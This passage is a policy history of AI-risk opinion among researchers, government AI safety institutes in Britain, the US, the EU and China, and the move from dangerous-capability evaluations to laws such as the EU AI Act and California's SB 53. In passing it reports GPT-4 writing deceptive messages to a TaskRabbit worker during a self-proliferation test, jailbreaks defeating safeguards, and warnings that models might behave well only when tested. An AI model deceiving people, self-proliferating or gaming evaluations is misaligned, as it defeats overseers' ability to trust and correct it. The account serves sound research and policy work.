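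Opinion may have moved since December 2024. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, in which nearly 40% of 103 researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), apparently writing about the same poll in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, says that more than half would slow or stop development. The poll is weak evidence of a trend because it had so few respondents and used a different question.

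Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts surveys, since their employers publish less than they used to. Interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research give some idea of their views. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, at about 50%. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative.

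None of this shows whether older researchers are harder to persuade. Zhang and colleagues compared safety answers by where people worked and studied, but not by age or subfield. They had looked up when people graduated, but used those dates only to compare people who replied with those who didn't. Senior researchers were less likely to reply. A third of respondents were still doctoral students, compared with a fifth of those who didn't reply. Field recorded respondents' years of experience but reported their opinions only by type of job.

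The closest thing to a test is AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a researcher expected human-level AI. But that question was about timing, and a researcher can expect it soon without thinking it dangerous.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun provide a small natural test of whether age and training explain researchers' views on AI risk. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, the kind of system behind today's AI. They had similar training. LeCun worked under Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s, and Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs a few years later.

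All three had also met the safety argument by 2015, when they signed the open letter that came out of the Puerto Rico meeting. In 2019 LeCun and Bengio publicly debated instrumental convergence with Russell. LeCun argued that nobody would be foolish enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Unfamiliarity with the idea therefore can't explain his scepticism.

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, held far more knowledge than any person but had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, which made him suspect that it had a better way of learning. Copies of a digital model can also share what each has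 learned almost instantly, whereas people have to explain things to each other.

In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years. Earlier that year he had said that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he took account of colleagues who thought the risk was lower. By August 2025 he was arguing that people would not be able to keep control of something much more intelligent than themselves, so they would need to build AI that cares about them as a mother cares about her baby.

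In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he and others had thought decades or even centuries away, might come within a few years or decades. ChatGPT's command of language had surprised him, and nobody knew how to make such a system reliably do what people intended. He told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

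He now chairs the International AI Safety Report and leads LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025. LawZero is trying to build an AI that makes predictions and explains things but has no goals of its own. In January 2026 he said this work had made him considerably more optimistic about finding a technical solution.

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, didn't change his mind. Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%. He expects machines to match people eventually, but he thinks that language models, which learn mostly from text, lack the lasting memory, planning ability and grasp of the physical world that even a cat has. He thinks people seek power because evolution made them social animals, and that a machine would have no such urge unless engineers built it in. He expects engineers to make AI safe through gradual improvement, as they did with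 jet engines. After leaving Meta to start a company that pursues a different kind of AI, he told the Financial Times in January 2026 that language models were a dead end for superintelligence.

Each man has interests that could influence him. Meta, where LeCun worked, gave its models away and stood to lose from rules on releasing them, and his new company benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. Bengio raises money for safety research. Hinton's position is the hardest to explain by self-interest, because he gave up a job and said that part of him regretted his life's work.

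Hinton was the oldest of the three but not the last to change his mind, which counts against the common reading of Planck's principle that age makes people reject new ideas. He looks more like the senior geologists who accepted early that continents move. Three men can't establish a general rule, but they are a clear counterexample to the claim that a field can take a new danger seriously only after its leaders die or retire.

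Their shared training can't explain why they ended up disagreeing, but it may help explain why Hinton and Bengio took so long to change their minds. Both had watched neural networks improve slowly for decades and expected human-level AI to be distant, so any danger that depended on it seemed distant too. Eight years passed between the 2015 letter and their public changes of mind, and new systems seem to have persuaded them more than new arguments did.

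The disagreement with LeCun is therefore partly testable. If language models can't plan, they should keep failing at long tasks however large they become. The growth in METR's time horizons counts against him, although he can reply that the horizons are far shorter for visual tasks, which are closer to what he has in mind. His claim that a very capable machine won't seek power unless somebody builds it to is harder to test safely.

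### What officials can do with the split

When famous scientists disagree, an official who has already made up their mind can cite whichever side agrees with them. This symbolic use of research works equally well for action and for delay. US senators heard from Bengio in July 2023 and from LeCun that September. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, and LeCun opposed it, so the governor could have cited a Turing Award winner whatever he decided.

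Officials can get a misleading picture of expert opinion even when they choose their advisers honestly. Suppose a minister picks three researchers at random from the latest AI Impacts sample, in which 51% put the risk at 10% or more. There is about a 13% chance (0.51³) that all three are in that group and about a 12% chance that none are. About a quarter of such panels would therefore be unanimous, divided almost equally between the two sides, and a minister who met one might reasonably think that the experts had reached a consensus.

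Disagreement about the size of a risk needn't prevent a decision. On a simple cost-benefit view, a precaution is worth taking when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *r* is the share of that risk the precaution removes, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost. The precaution is therefore worthwhile whenever *p* is above *C*/(*rL*).

In this example, all the figures are invented and the possible loss is £10 trillion. A testing programme that costs £100 million and removes 1% of the risk is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. A pause in development that costs £50 billion and removes 10% of the risk is worthwhile only if the probability is above 5%. If one expert estimates 10% and another 0.5%, an official who is unsure which to believe should fund the tests either way, but should support the pause only if they accept the higher estimate.

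The formula leaves room for political disagreement. LeCun might dispute *r* as well as *p*, since a test designed for language models would be of little use if the dangerous systems were of another kind. Officials can also disagree about how to put a price on extinction. But the surveys fit the same pattern, in that researchers broadly support more safety research and split evenly over the pace of development. An official who cites that split as a reason not to fund safety research is citing a disagreement about pace.

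Waiting is easier to defend when a measure is expensive, provided the official is waiting for specific evidence. For example, a minister persuaded by LeCun that language models cannot plan could say in advance which long, real-world task would show that they can, and what the government would do if a model completed it.

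## Governments hire their own AI specialists, 2023 to early 2025

A minister who promises to act once a model can complete some difficult task needs someone to run the test and judge the result. In early 2023, almost no government employed anyone who could do this. The specialists worked for AI companies, universities and a few non-profits, so officials had to rely on them to say what a new model could do. Governments then began to hire their own specialists, and most of the obstacles they met had little to do with whether ministers believed AI was dangerous.

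### The British taskforce

Computer Weekly reported that the UK government announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April 2023. Ministers told the UK Parliament that it would help the country adopt the next generation of safe AI, which is partly a commercial aim.

The emphasis shifted over the summer. In May Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis at 10 Downing Street. In a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished in 2026, he recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the executives. The reporters trace AISI to this meeting. But the government had announced the taskforce a month earlier, so the executives more likely redirected it than inspired it.

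Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June. The taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had about 1,500 civil servants. Only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). He had paused his doctorate to join in April.

Hogarth tracked the team's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which rose from three in June 2023 to over 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October (Hogarth, 2023). Growth then slowed, and in February 2024 Hogarth reported 168 years across 23 technical researchers, or about seven years each (*AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

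The recruits came from companies, non-profits and universities. Jade Leung left OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind. In July 2023 a potential recruit had told Hogarth that he might find some good people but would probably never get someone like Irving. Yarin Gal became a research director while keeping his post at Oxford. Others didn't stay long. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher, returned to academia after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, agreed to collaborate in another way.

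Sunak announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, Donelan told a House of Lords committee (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). A week later the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI poses significant risks. Nine leading companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release.

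By February 2024, about ten months after the government announced the taskforce, AISI had begun testing models before release. It published its first results in May, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). The testers examined models that were already public and found that even basic "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules) could defeat the built-in safeguards.

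Many of AISI's early leaders already took the danger from AI seriously, and Bengio sat on its advisory board with the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A sceptic could therefore suspect the institute of looking for what it expected to find. LeCun still welcomed it, because he thought the field was full of wild speculation and hoped AISI would supply hard data.

### Pay and hiring rules

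The taskforce found it hardest to persuade leading researchers to join, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. Companies offered far more money, more prestige and more chances to learn, and few AI specialists had considered working in government. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite American figures from 2017 showing that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs took government jobs, while over 65% went to the private sector.

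The Stack reported that AISI's first adverts offered between £85,000 and £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. Ordinary civil service pay scales don't go that high for such jobs, so AISI adds an allowance to the base salary. At the highest level in its *Technical Programme Manager* advert, the base salary is £68,770 and the "technical talent allowance" is £56,230 to £66,230. According to AISI's *Careers* page, the employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary alone, so it is worth about half what it would be if it were based on total pay.

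By 2026, staff below the senior leaders at the AI Security Institute (AISI) could earn up to £145,000. Many had turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, and some called their time at AISI a "tour of duty". No plausible allowance would match those offers, so AISI relies on people who want to do the work for its own sake or for a few years. It is still negotiating the details of pay, and its 2026 advert for an *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* lists "momentum on senior pay and technical allowance issues" as a sign of success in the job.

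Hiring also had to become faster. The British civil service normally must appoint people through fair and open competition. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 AISI asked the Commission, which enforces the hiring rules, for help.

The law already let the Commission exempt individual appointments when the civil service needed it. For AISI, the Commission tried "class approvals", which cover a type of job before anyone knows who will fill it. AISI could hire a small number of people without a separate request for each if it interviewed them on technical skills and behaviour and reported the results. The Commission later raised the number and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

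The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments from April to October 2025, all for 24 months. Several went to research or software engineers, on pay that the civil service normally reserves for directors. Unless AISI can keep these people by another route, it will have to replace them after two years, which is about how long a new president's appointees stay.

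In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, described other obstacles. Rigid promotion rules frustrated staff, and well-meant practices such as hiding candidates' names could make rare technical talent harder to spot. Security clearance was another problem because, although AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, a standard clearance usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence and the highest level usually requires ten. An expert who has just arrived from California may therefore be able to test a model but not explain the result in a classified meeting.

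That weakens one of the main arguments for having a government institute. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments can run national security tests, because these need very sensitive knowledge. For example, judging whether a chatbot's advice would help somebody make a chemical weapon takes one person who understands the model and another who understands the weapon, and they have to be able to talk to each other.

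### AISI's size and its powers

The New York Times reported that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. But AISI's *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, so the total must be higher than 100.

The £360 million is probably a total over several years. It can't be an annual budget, because AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the government granted £240 million in 2025. Added to the original £100 million, that makes £340 million. In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

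AISI's powers have grown much less than its staff. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the institute was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe or be responsible for any decision to release one. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding powers. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government by describing its commitment to research. A year later the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the latest plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

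Access to models is voluntary too, and companies don't tell AISI how they train them. Voluntary access let testing start without a law, and a developer may speak more freely to a body that can't fine it. The drawback became clear in 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. Ministers said in October that testing of the latest models was under way, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any such outcome is.

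Expertise in one part of government may also fail to reach another. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the chair of a House of Commons committee protested that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request to meet, and had then offered a date when members were away. The committee needed the meeting to finish its inquiry into AI and work.

### The United States, the European Union and China

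The White House announced an American institute during the Bletchley summit, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* noted. NIST is a government laboratory that develops measurements and voluntary standards, so it had the right scientific culture but no tradition of enforcing rules on companies.

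Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became the institute's director in February 2024, and Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, became its head of AI safety in April. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the institute access to their models. The institute and AISI then tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October, almost a year after the White House announcement.

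Money was the main constraint. The institute had about $10 million, and its successor was due to receive about the same in 2026, roughly a ninth of AISI's annual funding. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million pays for 33 people and leaves nothing for computing. Federal rules also capped most salaries at about $192,000 in 2024.

The executive order required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and test results to the government. But no statute established either this duty or the institute. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. This ended the reporting duty, but the voluntary agreements with the companies remained in place.

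The European Union, by contrast, gave its specialists legal powers. The European Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, before legislators had formally adopted the AI Act. The Office planned to employ more than 140 people, including technologists, lawyers and economists. Under the Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

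These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, more than two and a half years after the Commission created the Office. Meanwhile, the EU's ordinary pay scales made recruitment harder. In 2025 the Office also invited outside organisations to bid for about €9 million of contracts to help it assess dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts is supposed to support the Office. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" that a model may pose a serious risk, which can lead to a formal investigation. The Commission adopted the panel's rules in March 2025 and invited applications that June, a year after the Office had started work, so the Office spent its first year without the panel.

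In February 2025, around the time of an AI summit in Paris, Chinese experts presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a network of existing bodies rather than a single new laboratory, and its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. These members already had specialists and computers, so the association did not need to recruit, and each member still pays its own staff. The association serves mainly as a point of contact for foreign institutes.

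The association has no power over companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, holds that power. It published rules for public chatbots in July 2023 and approved the first chatbots seven weeks later. This was much quicker than anything in Europe or America, but the regulator already had staff and a system for registering online services. Its checks also concentrate on chatbots' output, including on politics, which is easier to examine than whether a model could help run a cyberattack.

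| | UK AISI | US institute | EU AI Office | China's association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over companies | None | None | Document requests, tests and fines, from August 2026 | None (the internet regulator has it) |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Compulsory from August 2026 | Through its members |
| Specialists | Over 30 researchers in May 2024, over 100 technical staff later | Probably a few dozen at most | A minority of 140 planned staff | Employees of its members |
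| Top pay, senior leaders aside | £135,000, later £145,000 | About $192,000 | EU pay scales | Varies by member |
| Time from decision to first test | 10 months | Almost 12 months | Over 30 months to get the power to test | No joint test announced at its launch |

The two institutes without legal powers were testing unreleased models within a year, while the EU took more than twice as long to gain the power to require such testing. A voluntary institute can learn quickly but must stop if a company or a foreign government tells it to. The EU's slower procedure gave it powers that don't depend on anyone's goodwill. A country could start with voluntary testing and make it compulsory later, once its specialists know what to ask for.

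### Borrowing knowledge from outside

Few public bodies can hire a hundred specialists, so most also draw on outside expertise. *Bridging the Expertise Gap* compares five ways of doing this. Von Knebel wrote the policy brief for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

A secondment is a temporary move of a specialist from a company or university into a public body, or the reverse. The host gets someone who can do the work immediately. The British taskforce brought in the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on secondment, and they helped design tests of AI's social effects. When secondees leave, they take their knowledge with them unless someone has written it down or learned the job from them.

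Advisory panels are cheap and quick to set up, and they can combine several disciplines. But their advice is easy to ignore, and its value depends on who the members are. The European expert group on which Tallinn served had only four ethicists among its 52 members. One participant complained of "extreme industrial weight", and the group removed proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of citizens.

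Consultations let anybody comment on a draft rule, so officials hear about practical problems they would otherwise miss. But a company can pay people to write fifty detailed pages, which a small charity usually can't afford. An official with a deadline and no technical training will struggle to tell which submissions are good. Regulators outside AI use two remedies. Peruvian regulators publish a list of comments received with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each, and Canada's energy regulator pays non-profit groups to prepare evidence.

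Joint research produces tools as well as advice. The British taskforce worked with ARC Evals, the group that became METR, and by February 2024 AISI had 22 partner organisations (AI Safety Institute, 2024). These partners helped build tests that its own small team could not have built in time. However, a public body may come to depend on a partner's equipment or staff, and academic partners may turn out to have industry funding.

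In a supervised trial, or "regulatory sandbox", a company tests a product under relaxed rules while the regulator watches. Britain's financial regulator pioneered the method in 2016. Officials get hands-on experience and companies like the flexibility, but a programme often costs six figures, and participating companies may get preferential treatment. The method probably suits a bank's new app better than a frontier model. A bank can limit its app to 500 customers, but a handful of users could do serious damage with a model that writes attack software.

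Von Knebel warns that all these arrangements can leave an institution more dependent on outsiders if it never builds its own expertise. One way to avoid this is to have the specialists teach other officials. Wallich and a colleague at AISI developed a course on frontier AI that has reached over 400 civil servants, out of about half a million.

### Does borrowed expertise lead to capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when public regulation shifts toward the interests of those it regulates. An institute full of people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, many of whom may go back, is obviously at risk. Von Knebel distinguishes three forms of capture. Officials may be influenced by money or the prospect of a job. They may come to see people in the industry as colleagues and defer to them. Or they may depend on information the companies have selected.

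Hogarth's case shows that removing a financial conflict of interest can be expensive. He had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026 its valuation could soon reach $900 billion. The taskforce's other appointees had to follow DSIT's conflict-of-interest rules and the standard limits on jobs after leaving.

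Research on former regulators supports both sides. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied examiners at the US patent office, who are technical specialists much like AISI's. The examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and those patents received fewer citations, a sign of lower quality. Von Knebel also cites evidence that regulatory commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their final year in office.

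By contrast, Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers who worked on cases for the US financial markets regulator between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined firms defending companies against the regulator had generally been tougher than their colleagues, except for those who joined firms in Washington. Other studies that von Knebel reviews found that industry often prefers to hire regulators with a reputation for toughness. Regulators who hope for such jobs therefore have good reason to develop expertise and show it.

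These results may differ because the employers wanted different things. A law firm sells its clients skill in fighting regulators, which a lawyer shows by winning difficult cases. A company applying for a patent gains directly when the examiner is lenient. An AI company could want either skill or leniency from an AISI tester, because it needs people who are good at breaking into models and would also like a reassuring test report.

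For now, AISI staff have less to offer a future employer than a patent examiner does, because AISI can't approve or block a model. If Parliament gives it that power, the case for a waiting period before staff can join a developer will become much stronger. But waiting periods discourage recruits, who are already hard to find.

Dependence on companies for access may be a greater danger than the staff's future jobs. Even if every tester is incorruptible, an institute that publishes an embarrassing result could lose early access to the next model. AISI hasn't obviously been lenient with companies. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it has published much of its research. But it shares many results only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders can't tell whether it has softened or withheld anything.

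Keeping industry people out would not remove the problem either. Reuel and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand the software later implicated in two fatal crashes, so it went through as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny, although limited resources and industry pressure also contributed. A regulator without specialists has to believe what companies tell it. Nearly all the expertise in frontier AI is in the companies, so borrowing some of it seems safer than borrowing none, provided the public body can also hire from universities and non-profits and can check a company's claims itself.

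### The International AI Safety Report

Countries that can't build an institute need another source of advice. At Bletchley the UK government commissioned Bengio to chair what became the International AI Safety Report, a report on the science of AI risk modelled partly on the IPCC's climate reports. Independent experts, mostly academics, write it, and AISI provides the secretariat.

Governments take part in the AI report through an advisory panel of representatives from about 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The representatives comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in. At the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them a reason to accept the result but takes a lot of negotiation. The AI report also makes no policy recommendations, so governments have less to disagree about.

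The procedure is fast for international science. The panel first met in January 2024, and the writers published an interim report that May, six and a half months after the summit. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, while a full cycle of IPCC reports takes five to seven years.

AI changes a lot in a year, so Bengio and his colleagues added two shorter updates in 2025, one in October on capabilities and one in November on safeguards and risk management. Without them, an official reading the January 2025 edition that autumn would have learned nothing from it about models released since the previous winter. But a short update can cover only a few topics and gives reviewers less time to catch mistakes.

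The report can't replace a national institute, because it summarises published research and includes no model testing of its own. It will therefore miss any danger that a company has found but not disclosed. It is most useful for making officials aware of findings and giving them reason to believe them, since a minister in a country with no AI specialists can reasonably trust a finding that 100 specialists have agreed on. However, the same chair has led every edition and his views on the danger are well known, so a government that disagrees with him may discount the whole report.

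The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has broader political support and a slower procedure. In September 2024, UN members promised to create the panel, but they did not agree on its terms until August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel's members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The panel covers non-military AI, including its effects on development and inequality.

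Each year the panel must produce a report that is relevant to policy but doesn't recommend specific policies. The UN scheduled the first report for a meeting in Geneva in July 2026, 22 months after the original promise. Bengio's group had needed less than seven months for its interim report. In return for the longer wait, countries that had no part in the Bletchley process got a vote on who would sit on the panel. That may make them more willing to believe its findings, but the United States voted against the appointments.

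## From a proposed test to a legal duty, 2023 to 2026

Even after an official accepts a finding, turning it into a rule can take years. For example, in May 2023 researchers proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities and tying safeguards to the results. A developer whose model can run a cyberattack would have to guard it more closely, hold it back or stop training. In August 2026, the European Union gained the power to fine companies that ignore this idea.

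### The first tests and the proposal

ARC Evals, as METR was then called, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. METR published *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) on 17 March 2023, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The testers wanted to know whether a model could "self-proliferate", meaning earn money, rent computers and run copies of itself without human help. The version of GPT-4 they tried could not, though in one test it wrote deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

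ARC had no right to this access. OpenAI said in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it was committed to independent auditing, but in the same passage it declined to disclose the model's size, its training method and the amount of computing used to train it, citing competition as well as safety.

In December 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* that four simple AI agents could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks relevant to self-proliferation. The case for a rule therefore rested on what later models might do.

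*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) turned such tests into a plan for governing AI. It defined extreme risks by the scale of harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception, acquiring weapons and self-proliferation. It proposed capability evaluations to test for these, and alignment evaluations to test whether a model tends to use them harmfully when nobody has asked it to.

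Developers would then use the results to decide whether to continue training, whether and how to release the model, what to tell outsiders, and how tightly to secure the system. Shevlane and colleagues also proposed a shortcut, in which a developer treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that people will misuse it or that it will misbehave. The shortcut made the plan much easier to adopt because it doesn't require alignment evaluations, which they expected to be the hardest to build.

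They suggested that policymakers set up a formal channel for reporting results, require external audits, and make clear that developers should not release models that pose extreme risks. In a mature system, they added, developers might need permission from an auditor or a regulator before a risky training run.

Shevlane and colleagues warned that passing a test proves little about whether a model is safe. Testers may overlook a danger, a model may have abilities that nobody has discovered, and a model that can tell it is being tested might behave well for that reason. Developers could also train a model to pass, which the researchers compared to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

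The idea reached AI developers easily at first, since 13 of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, had helped organise a workshop on these tests in February 2023. She later moved to AISI, and her co-author Paul Christiano moved to its American counterpart.

### Companies write their own rules

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023, less than four months after the paper. Anthropic modelled it on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms:

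- AI Safety Level 1 covers systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess.
- Level 2 covers models that show early signs of danger but give little practical help beyond a search engine. Anthropic put Claude here.
- Level 3 covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a low level of autonomy.
- Level 4 and above had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to write the safeguards for level 4 before it reached level 3.

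Each level brings stricter safeguards. Anthropic would not release a level 3 model if expert testers trying to misuse it found any meaningful catastrophic risk. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, it would have to stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. Its board approved the policy, and only the board could change it.

Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the general approach and with advice on testing for autonomy. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) said that any such policy should specify the capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue. METR already expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and regarded them as a first step that worried companies could take on their own.

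Anthropic had added a stated point at which it would stop, which the original plan had left fairly loose. But the company now set the levels, ran most of the tests and judged the results. Its version left out the external auditor, the regulator and most of the alignment testing.

The British government spread the idea further before the Bletchley summit by promoting "responsible capability scaling" and asking leading companies to publish their policies. Anthropic welcomed this in *Responsible Capability Scaling* and called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

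OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. The first version rated models from low to critical risk in four areas, including cyberattacks and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The framework defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could do serious harm without extra protection, and the company planned tests to detect when a model was approaching them.

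Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits all three frameworks with clear triggers, firm promises to withhold models and named decision-makers, but criticizes them for dealing almost entirely with prevention. If a model escaped from one company's servers, or a cyberattack disabled a laboratory's biological safety systems, neither the other companies nor the government would know in advance what anyone else planned to do. Shevlane and colleagues had wanted developers to report worrying results to each other and to regulators, but the frameworks mostly left this out. Mengesha proposes that a public authority collect everyone's plans before a crisis, which nobody has tried.

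Companies could also weaken their promises. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards, but it loosened that commitment in 2026. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without them.

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates as well as the main American developers. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep risks below an intolerable level.

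Getting so many companies to agree was an achievement, but each could choose its own threshold, and those that broke their commitments faced no consequences. Several missed the February 2025 deadline. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to turn some of it into law.

### Four laws

The EU legislated first because it already had a law in progress. When Shevlane and colleagues published their paper, the AI Act had been in negotiation for two years. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which wanted to protect their AI companies, proposed leaving the most general models to codes of conduct. The compromise reached that December kept binding duties for the most powerful of these models. Their developers must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce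 large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Act gives little detail on what makes a good evaluation. A Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late, supplies that detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from around a thousand participants. The chairs and vice-chairs included Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who both co-wrote the May 2023 paper, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had been the only frontier AI researcher in his British department. Under the Code, a developer must write a framework with risk tiers, test for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and send the AI Office a report before release.

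This restored much of the original plan, including outside evaluators. A developer may do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if it can't find anyone qualified. Signing is optional. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it can show compliance in another way.

California enacted a frontier AI law on its second attempt. State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended starting with transparency. He signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

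SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. It doesn't require an audit, prescribe any particular test, or set a level of danger at which a developer must stop, so a developer with a weak framework can comply easily. The strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

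This law was possible partly because Congress had rejected the Trump administration's proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI rules (*Regulating AI*, 2026).

New York's RAISE Act became weaker after the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law. The final version dropped the ban and cut the top fine to $3 million, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

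Illinois's audits of developers are due to begin in 2028, more than four and a half years after the May 2023 paper included such audits among its main requests.

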